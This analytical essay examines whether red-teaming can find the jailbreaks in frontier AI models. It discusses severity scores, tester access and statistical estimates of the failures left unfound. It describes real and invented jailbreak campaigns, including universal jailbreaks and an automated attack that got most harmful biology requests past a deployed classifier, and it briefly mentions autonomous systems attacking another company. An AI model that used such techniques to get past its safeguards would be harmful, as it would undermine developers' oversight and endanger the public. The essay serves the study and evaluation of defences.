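The scores below are for a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find flaws in business software. Anthropic's descriptions largely determine the first and last scores, but the middle two are matters of judgement.

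| Axis | Facts about the invented jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It finds dangerous flaws that no other available model can find, and greatly speeds up experts | 4 |
| Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works on | It works on several types of flaw in many programs | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort an attack takes | It needs a skilled user and many retries | 1 |
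| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get the technique | A specialist spent months on it and told only the developer | 0 |

The total is 8. Suppose that this corresponds to a medium rating, CJS-2. Assessors can raise this provisional rating but not lower it, and they might raise it here if the jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in software that millions of people use. If someone then posted the technique online, the discoverability score would go from zero to the maximum.

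If several freely available models can find the same flaws a year later, the capability gain falls to zero. Under Anthropic's rules, a zero on that axis ends the scoring at CJS-0, even though the jailbreak works exactly as well as before. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that found it in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that finds it today gets a zero because every scanner already detects it.

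This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it gives a developer a lot of freedom to decide that a failure doesn't count. The developer chooses which models to compare with its own and judges whether their outputs are equivalent. The rule against lowering a rating doesn't prevent this, because the capability score comes first and can end the assessment. Anthropic has reduced the problem somewhat by naming the models it used in the Amazon case and by drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Having someone outside the company assign the scores would be a stronger check.

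Even an impartial severity score is a poor measure of whether testers can find failures. The same jailbreak scores lower if a government institute keeps it confidential than if Pliny posts it. A developer could therefore truthfully report no critical jailbreaks while skilled private testers kept getting past its model's safeguards.

The opposite policy, treating every bypass as grounds for withdrawal, would be no more informative, because every current model would probably fail.

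### Announced successes and missing failures

People who jailbreak a famous model have good reason to announce it, while people who try and fail rarely post anything. Anthropic's public bounty on a heavily defended system produced two successful jailbreaks and roughly 100,000 failed attempts. If the two successes had been posted on social media as screenshots, readers would have seen them but not the failures.

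Companies have the opposite incentive. Anthropic's launch post mentioned that bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks. It omitted their two narrower successes and the fact that they were attacking Opus 4.8, both of which appear in the system card.

Repeated coverage adds to the distortion, because a casual reader could easily merge three findings of very different seriousness into one disastrous jailbreak. Hall traced the export order to Pliny's jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) linked the order to UK AISI's work and also mentioned reports about Amazon. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

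The other distortion comes from judging a jailbreak by how alarming its output looks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, an automated scorer flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five other models judged them again, with at least four having to agree. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged answers for one attack method on Opus 4.8 but 93.8% for another on Fable 5.1, so readers cannot correct unchecked success counts by a standard percentage.

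The judges also disagreed, with one labeling 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful and another only 20.0%. They all judged text, which can be clearly malicious without containing instructions that work.

The panel still confirmed 620 harmful answers from Fable 5. These are real failures, but few were of the kind at issue in June. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, and attempts to get help with exploit development or ransomware almost never succeeded. The newer Fable 5.1 did worse overall. On two attack methods used against both models, 8.19% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5. A stronger attacking program may account for some of that difference.

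### How much a jailbreak damages the answers

A jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task. To measure this, researchers need questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes experiments on models trained to refuse harmless questions, including school-level maths problems. One jailbreak cut accuracy on the maths by up to 91%, while another did not reduce it at all. The experiments found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

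More capable models have weakened developers' hope, based on that evidence, that many successful jailbreaks would yield useless answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. It tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a careful attacker might. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

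Jailbreaks lowered scores more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, scores fell by 21.8% on the test that relied most on reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. Longer jailbreaks also tended to lower scores more. Many of the 28 jailbreaks required the model to decode disguised text before it could start on the question, and weaker models often failed to decode it.

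The strongest attack, UK AISI's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, it got between 92% and 100% of them past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on the model. Making the attack better at evading the classifier did not make the answers worse. Trajectory Labs had less success in about five days of trying the method against Fable's cyber safeguards. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks.

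Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance most on long tasks. In a preliminary agent test, Zhu and colleagues measured an average performance loss of 40% from a subset of their jailbreaks. But OpenAI's best internal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 barely reduced its performance on long hacking tasks. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on such losses when they argue that a model is safe.

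### Which public claims count

A public claim is useful evidence if it specifies which system people attacked, how hard they tried and what the answers would let an attacker do. Pliny's claim about Fable 5 doesn't specify all of this, and neither does a company's bare denial, so both are weak evidence.

Amazon's finding supports a limited version of the pessimists' case. Outsiders found a gap within days of launch, and Anthropic took it seriously enough to train a new classifier. But Anthropic had directed most of its testers towards exploits, ransomware and intrusions, so they may have missed the gap because they weren't trying to get the model to find simple flaws in code. The finding would be much stronger evidence if someone showed that the technique also uncovered flaws that weaker models miss.

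The public bounty gives the optimists some support because its results include failed attempts as well as successful ones, though mostly by people without automated tools, against a different model. UK AISI's work is better evidence, and both sides can use it. Its experts got malicious answers from the launch version of Fable 5 within hours, but after about two more days they still could not make the model complete a long attack reliably.

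## Whether the misses come from limits of time, access and model version

People who trust sustained search say testers miss jailbreaks because many of them get days when they need months, see no more of the system than a customer does, or attack a version that the company later changes. If those limits are to blame, developers can find most of the remaining failures by inviting testers earlier and showing them more of the system. If not, these changes will help testers find more jailbreaks before launch, but about as many will remain afterwards.

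### How long testers get

Complaints about rushed testing have mostly concerned OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some staff and outside groups had only days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, according to the newspaper, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote the same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time.

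These tests mainly measured what a model can do, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Still, a team that stopped after a week would have missed whatever GPT-4's testers needed two months to find.

Some later tests lasted longer. UK AISI began attacking the biology safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025 and worked in weekly rounds, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an unofficial summary of a company post. GPT-5 came out that August. METR, a nonprofit, had a month to assess the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though it was looking for misaligned behaviour, not jailbreaks.

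Lack of time doesn't explain the weaknesses in OpenAI's cyber safeguards. UK AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards and often only hours in each round on GPT-5.6, so even a team with one week would probably have found something. Lack of time is a better explanation for Fable 5, because UK AISI had little more than two days with the launch version, and nobody knows what it would have found in a month.

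Limits on computing can also cut a test short. When UK AISI measured GPT-5.5's hacking ability, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (fragments of text) for each short task and 100 million for each simulated network. OpenAI reports that the model's results were still improving at those limits, so an attacker who used more tokens might get better results than the testers did.

### Hours before and after launch

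A model's users vastly outnumber its testers, so they might soon spend more hours looking for jailbreaks than testers did before launch. Anthropic said that governments, private firms and its own staff spent "thousands of hours in total" red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI gives no hours for GPT-5.6. As a rough estimate, the four private organisations that tested it would have spent 4,000 hours if each had five people working 40 hours a week for five weeks.

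Suppose testers spend 5,000 hours on a model, and 10 million people then use it for an average of half an hour each in the first week. The user figures are invented.

| Group | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Testers before launch | Thousands of hours, taken as 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All users, first week | 10 million people, half an hour each | 5,000,000 |
| Users who try a jailbreak | 1 in 1,000 users | 5,000 |
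| Skilled users who try a jailbreak | 1 in 100 of those who try | 50 |

On these assumptions, users as a whole match the testers' hours within a week, but skilled users alone would take about two years. The answer depends mostly on how persistent the skilled users are. If each of the 100 skilled users in this example spent 40 hours a week on the model instead of half an hour, together they would put in 4,000 hours a week. If one of them succeeds and posts the method, the others can use it too.

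A jailbreak in the first week is weak evidence that the testers did poor work, because by the end of that week a hundred determined people could, between them, have searched for nearly as long as the testers did.

### What invited testers can see

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the four private organisations most of the grey-box access that UK AISI had, though it doesn't mention showing them the exact policy wording. Their connection behaved like the product but also showed them the safety monitor's reasoning and each classifier's result while they tested.

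Each kind of information reduces guesswork. Testers can learn from the policy which help is permitted and which is forbidden, from the classifier's verdict whether an attempt was flagged, and from the monitor's reasoning why. OpenAI calls this access unprecedented and reports that it let testers probe likely weak points far more systematically than they could have through the ordinary product.

Anthropic's arrangement with the UK and US institutes went further in one respect by providing models with no protection, full protection and several levels in between, so that testers could develop an attack on a less protected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them its list of known vulnerabilities, the specific requests it wanted to block and the criteria for judging the answers. The two sides spoke every day during critical periods.

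All this depends on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic announced the end of the export controls and, in the same post, promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests.

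### Researchers without an invitation

Other outsiders have to work through ordinary accounts, and a company may ban them for doing the same work it pays its red-teamers to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Protection from suspension may matter more in practice, because a researcher who loses an account has to stop work even without a legal threat.

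UK AISI had such an exemption when it developed its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. An independent researcher who triggered the classifiers as often might have lost their account before finishing.

When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic announced a programme through which researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The announcement didn't explain what protection researchers would have while looking for jailbreaks.

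Weak protection for researchers also makes the record of jailbreaks found after launch harder to use. If some skilled people avoid searching and others don't report what they find, a model will seem to have fewer jailbreaks than it does. Its developer could then wrongly credit better testing for the low number.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes assessors who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

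Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced employee-like access for METR. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

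A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' terms differ, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo and Transluce study the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire studies their internals.

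| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Time | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to come out; information from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | — |
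| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | — | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask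 to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Most of these assessors study what a model does of its own accord, so their reports will probably contain little evidence on whether better access uncovers more jailbreaks. Accenture's work is more relevant because it includes red-teaming and tests of the safeguards.

Better access for assessors also doesn't guarantee better evidence for everyone else. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from a single internal document on terms that let Anthropic veto the review, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR saw much more for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic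 in October 2026* (2026). White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a House of Commons committee that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

If companies apply similar redactions to jailbreak testing, assessors may learn whether access was the problem without being able to show anyone why.

### The version tested and the version released

Giving testers more time often means giving them an earlier version of the model. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during its training, and the developer may keep training the model after sharing it. OpenAI has let outside evaluators test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For o3, it supplied early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

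Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint. External testers often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, which was too late to catch problems in models companies were already using internally. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The failure arose well before there was a final checkpoint to test. Although the incident wasn't a jailbreak, it shows why testing only the finished model doesn't fully solve the version problem.

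The model is also only part of what users get. Developers place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. OpenAI uses one to tell GPT-5.6 when to ask for confirmation before a risky action, partly because it can change those instructions quickly if it finds a problem. Agent products add tools, memory and a way to recover from mistakes, and OpenAI warns that this setup can change how well a model performs. A jailbreak may therefore work better or worse in an agent than in a plain chat.

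Classifiers vary within a single family of models. The activation classifiers that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 protect Sol and Terra but not Luna, the cheapest of the three, and OpenAI trains them separately for each model. Testing that finds no flaws in Sol's safeguards therefore doesn't rule out flaws in Luna's. Approved cybersecurity and biology users also get a more permissive configuration than the general public.

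GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a mismatch, because the configuration problem stopped UK AISI from checking the repairs that followed its universal cyber jailbreak. OpenAI reports in the system card that the final version blocked the serious jailbreaks from its other outside campaigns, but it gives no such result for UK AISI's, the only one known to have worked on every malicious cyber request supplied. OpenAI may have tested that jailbreak itself without reporting the result.

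The jailbreak took six hours to invent, and retesting it should take much less time. A delay of a day or two might have been enough to fix the configuration and rerun the attack, which supports the view that some of the uncertainty about releases is avoidable.

Fable 5 is a better example of how to handle a late change. Anthropic added a classifier in June, after the pre-launch testing, so the system was no longer quite the one testers had attacked. But CAISI tested the new safeguards before the model became available again.

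Apollo tested what OpenAI calls a "representative checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, not the final model. OpenAI also treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more parallel computing. It tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference could matter. Both substitutions may be reasonable, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgment that the versions are similar enough.

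A model's scores can also shift after release. In April, GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe answers to 97.9% of a set of difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing. In July, OpenAI published a score of 94.0% for what it calls the latest version of the model, which means the failure rate almost tripled, from 2.1% to 6.0%. The scores for three older models were identical in the April and July system cards, which suggests that OpenAI reran the test only for GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that results vary somewhat between runs and that its grading methods change over time, so the model may not have become less safe. Still, a launch score may be only a rough guide to how the system performs a few months later.

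These changes can make a model harder or easier to break than the version testers saw. Late repairs usually make it harder. Efforts to refuse fewer harmless requests can make it easier, as Anthropic warned when it deployed Opus 4 with classifiers that were smaller and less strict than the ones the public had attacked. No confirmed jailbreak in the record got past testers because they had the wrong version, so version mismatch is more a reason to doubt clean results than an explanation of known misses.

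### Does better access leave fewer jailbreaks?

If poor testing conditions caused the misses, testers with better access should find more jailbreaks before launch, and outsiders should find fewer afterwards. The cleanest test would be to give equally skilled teams different levels of access to the same system. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports having done this.

The first prediction has some support from people who ran the tests. Anthropic concluded that deeper access let the government teams find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, and that long collaborations uncovered more complex ones than single evaluations did. It doesn't report how many the same teams would have found with an ordinary customer's access. The teams found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, so even this deeper access didn't let them find them all before launch.

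Other results suggest that time and protection from bans may sometimes matter more to testers than seeing inside the safeguards. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers needed very little access, but it took months and accounts exempt from bans. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks that used a model's weights were less reliable than those that didn't.

The second prediction is harder to check. After launch, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose testers had the best access OpenAI had ever given. But it also found none for GPT-5.5, whose testers had less access. FAR.AI used combinations of known techniques, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two models.

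What privileged testers find is also an unreliable guide to what attackers would have found. If a lock has three dials with ten positions each, someone who can see whether each dial is right needs at most 30 tries. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may need 1,000, or about 500 on average. If each failure carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban, the first person has at least a 74% chance of finishing (0.99³⁰), while a person who needs 500 tries has less than a 1% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

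Real safeguards don't give such clear feedback, but seeing a classifier's verdicts live helps testers in the same way, and invited testers don't have to worry about bans. They can therefore find some jailbreaks that almost nobody else could have found. Fixing those is still worthwhile, because a leaked technique can work for people who never saw a classifier's verdict. But it may not reduce the number of jailbreaks that outsiders find after launch. A developer could double the number found in testing and see no fall afterwards, even if the testers did excellent work.

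GPT-5.6 is the hardest case to explain by limits of time, access and model version. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, so it had enough time and access to find them. OpenAI fixed those specific jailbreaks but released the model while UK AISI still expected to find similar ones. More weeks of testing would have reduced the risk only if each fix also blocked jailbreaks other than the one that prompted it.

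## Whether finding and fixing uses up the stock of failures

If a model has a limited number of serious jailbreaks, each round of finding and fixing leaves fewer for attackers. But if the number is practically endless, a developer could repair jailbreaks for years and the next attacker would find another about as easily. Nobody can count the jailbreaks that testers have missed, but ecologists and software engineers have long used what they found in a search to estimate what they missed, and some of their methods apply to red-teaming.

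### What a run of failed attempts rules out

If every attempt on a system has the same small chance p of success, independent of the other attempts, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. This drops to 5% when np reaches about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So if n attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

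Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, which sets an upper limit of 3/n after n attempts without a success, the chance of finding one is probably below 1.5 in 100,000 per attempt. The red-teamers did find one high-risk jailbreak that wasn't universal. After one success the limit is about 4.7/n, so for high-risk jailbreaks it is about 2.4 in 100,000.

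These numbers are small, but attackers could make far more attempts than the testers did. The table shows how many successes different success rates would produce over ten million attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Chance that 198,000 attempts all fail | Expected successes in ten million attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in 100,000 | 5% | 150 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 82% | 10 | Almost certain |
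| 1 in 10 million | 98% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.8% | 0.1 | 10% |

Anthropic's result makes the first row unlikely. A clean test was likely under all of the other three, so the result barely distinguishes between them, even though the differences would matter a great deal to an attacker.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. That result is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would give no harmful answers only about one time in 200. But a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would give none 95% of the time.

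Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks to measure very rare failures and look for other kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Even a run of 100,000 independent prompts with no failures would be less than twice as likely if the claim were true as it would be if the rate had not changed.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but a good attacker learns from each refusal, so a hundred rewrites of a prompt amount to one long attempt. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, and a second trial has to start afresh with a different person or random seed. If Anthropic's 198,000 attempts came from 60 independent campaigns (an invented figure), the rule of three would give a limit of 5% per campaign. At that limit, if a hundred equally skilled people attacked the system, about five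 of them might succeed.

The limit also applies only to attackers like the ones who took part. A success rate depends on the attacker's method as well as the system, so the failure of people typing prompts to break a system is only weak evidence that it would withstand a new automated attack.

One skilled campaign can still provide more evidence than thousands of benchmark prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If that team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence, if the unsafe system failed once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often.

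But if the team would also break 85% of the acceptably safe systems, its failure to break a system shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. This makes UK AISI's results harder to interpret. Its testers have found universal jailbreaks in nearly every system they attacked, so their success alone doesn't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. The number of hours they need to find a jailbreak is more informative.

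To properly weigh a red team's failure to break a model, a developer needs to know how often the same team breaks a system with a known weakness. Kaur writes that companies routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the result. In nine public safety documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

### The chance that the next find is new

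Testers can judge how much their methods have left to find by how often new jailbreaks repeat known tricks. If the last fifty finds were all variations on known tricks, the team has probably found most of what its methods can reach, but if half were unlike anything before, most of it is still to be found.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes how Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the missing mass while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. Here, the missing mass is the probability that the next failure found is of a kind not seen before.

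Suppose a red team has collected 300 successful jailbreaks and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of the kinds have only one example. Any of the 300 could have been found last, and it would have been of a new kind only if it was one of those 12 examples. So 12 in 300, or 4%, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next find will be of a new kind.

An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the estimate's largest likely error that holds for any mix of kinds, but this limit is loose for small collections. With 300 finds, it is as much as 30 percentage points at 95% confidence, and lowering it to three points would take nearly 29,000 finds. The actual error will usually be much smaller. In this example, chance variation would probably move the estimate by a point or two.

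A missing mass of 4% could come from one kind of failure that the team was unlucky to miss, or from ten thousand kinds that are each very rare, so it doesn't mean that the team has found 96% of the kinds. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing kinds are.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a kind of attack. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the 8,648 successful attacks in their contest into 27 strategies. If every strategy appeared at least twice, the estimated missing mass is zero, so by this estimate the contest found every strategy. But if each differently worded attack is its own kind, almost every successful attack is new and the missing mass is close to 100%. The most useful rule for a developer would be to count two jailbreaks as the same kind when one repair stops both. The missing mass would then estimate how often the next jailbreak will need a new repair.

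Software engineers have taken this approach furthest in fuzzing, where a program generates huge numbers of inputs and feeds them to the software under test. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to sampling insects in a rainforest, with each distinct behaviour of the software as a species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs.

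The comparison helps most when testers have found no vulnerabilities to count. They can count rare behaviours instead. A new vulnerability will presumably show up as a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability. A red team could try counting partial successes in a similar way, such as prompts that get past one classifier but not the next.

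According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the method's estimate covers only attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. A developer can use it to judge whether another month of the same testing would find little, but not to predict what a better team would find. This limitation matters more for jailbreaks than for ordinary bugs.

Learning also makes the estimate too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that when a fuzzer uses feedback from earlier inputs, its chance of finding a particular error rises over time, and proposes corrections. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that the standard method can instead overstate the risk when parts of a program depend on one another. Human red-teamers probably learn in less regular ways than a fuzzer does, so correcting for their learning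 would be harder.

### What two teams' overlap suggests

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching another batch later. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, works in principle for any two independent searches.

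Suppose one red team finds 20 jailbreaks and another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all jailbreaks, the total is 15 × 4 = 60. Together the teams found 30 different ones (20 + 15 − 5), which leaves 30 that neither found.

This estimate is probably too low, because some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, and the overlap makes their searches look more thorough than they were. The next table gives an invented case in which the teams get almost exactly the same results, although the true total is much higher.

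| Jailbreaks | Number that exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Both teams find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Hard | 200 | 10 | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 220 | 20 | 15 | About 5 |

The formula still gives about 60, but about 190 jailbreaks remain unfound instead of 30. No one could detect the difference from the two teams' lists. A third team using different methods might detect it, if it produced a long list that hardly overlapped with either one.

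The estimate can also be too high. If one team works on biology and the other on hacking, they may share no finds, and the formula would divide by zero, implying an infinite supply of failures. Estimates based on small overlaps are unreliable in any case. With three shared finds instead of five, the estimate would be 100, and with eight it would be about 38.

OpenAI is in a good position to make this calculation. Four private organisations and UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6 over roughly the same period, but OpenAI has not published how many jailbreaks each team found or how many the teams had in common. Those figures would be some of the most useful evidence on whether testers were close to running out of jailbreaks to find, if OpenAI also explained how it decided that two jailbreaks were the same.

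### A defender who finds 10,000 bugs

The best-known argument that defenders lose this race comes from *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge. Anderson imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, has 1,000 hours a year to look for one. Brian, a defender who works for the army, has ten million hours a year.

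With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours on average (a billion divided by a million). Paddy therefore finds one bug in the first year, and Brian finds about 10,000. But that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that Brian missed the bug Paddy found.

Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Those results would require 100 million hours, so either the hours or the results are wrong. The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's point. Anderson also writes that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, but at ten million hours a year the chance would still be only about 10%.

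The example makes the pessimistic view precise. Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy, who still gets in. But the example depends on two assumptions that may not hold for jailbreaks.

One assumption is that all bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose the system also has 1,000 easy bugs, each of which takes a million hours to find on average. Together, the easy bugs turn up as often as the million hard ones, so about half of Paddy's finds will be easy bugs. Brian, with ten million hours, has almost certainly found all the easy bugs, so the chance that he already has Paddy's bug rises from 1% to about 50%. Unequal difficulty therefore makes a defender underestimate how many failures remain, but it also makes the defender more likely to have found the one a casual attacker finds.

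The other assumption is that each repair removes one bug. Anderson notes that a single fix might remove many. Suppose the million bugs come in families of 100, and fixing any bug fixes its whole family. After ten million hours, Brian has a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of having fixed Paddy's bug, instead of 1%. With families of 500, the chance is over 99%.

Something like this has happened in ordinary software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, cites figures from Google's Android. Mistakes in handling memory accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 but less than 20% by 2025, after developers began writing new code in languages that prevent such mistakes.

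The number of jailbreaks a developer fixes therefore matters less than how many similar ones each fix removes. Anthropic's exchange classifier dealt with a whole family of jailbreaks at once, while OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6 seem to have been much narrower.

### Whether software runs out of flaws

Software companies have been finding and fixing security flaws for decades, so their records should show whether the supply shrinks. Rescorla's 2004 paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, examined how quickly people found flaws in particular releases of several products, and couldn't rule out that the rate stayed constant for years. It found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. It did find one for Red Hat 6.2, but that decline could have had causes other than a shrinking supply of flaws.

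Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found a decline in reports of older flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had always put security first. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study began. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

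Their statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end, which leaves about 40. Half of the original flaws that people found took more than two and a half years to find, and later versions added another 53. A follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

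A falling number of reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, how long they searched or how skilled they were. Public records of jailbreaks usually omit this information too.

Better tools can also find old flaws that earlier searches missed. In 2026, AI systems began to find software flaws in large numbers, and the number of flaws publicly recorded from January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. Lbath and colleagues looked for severe flaws that had been in the code for at least ten years. In the code they could date, people reported such flaws 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. They conclude that the records show "no sign of exhaustion so far". However, they could date only a small part of the world's software, and few records list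 the tool that found the flaw.

Those flaws had survived years of expert review and automated testing. An estimate of the remaining flaws based on earlier finds would have covered only those that people could find with the tools of the time.

Mozilla is more hopeful about the same technology. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find. An older Claude model had led to 22 fixes shortly before. An excellent human researcher could have found any of the flaws, and Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can eventually find them all.

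We would expect a surge of finds early in a clean-up, whether or not the supply of flaws is limited. The better test will come when Mozilla searches the same code again with an equally capable model. If it finds far fewer flaws, that will support Mozilla's view.

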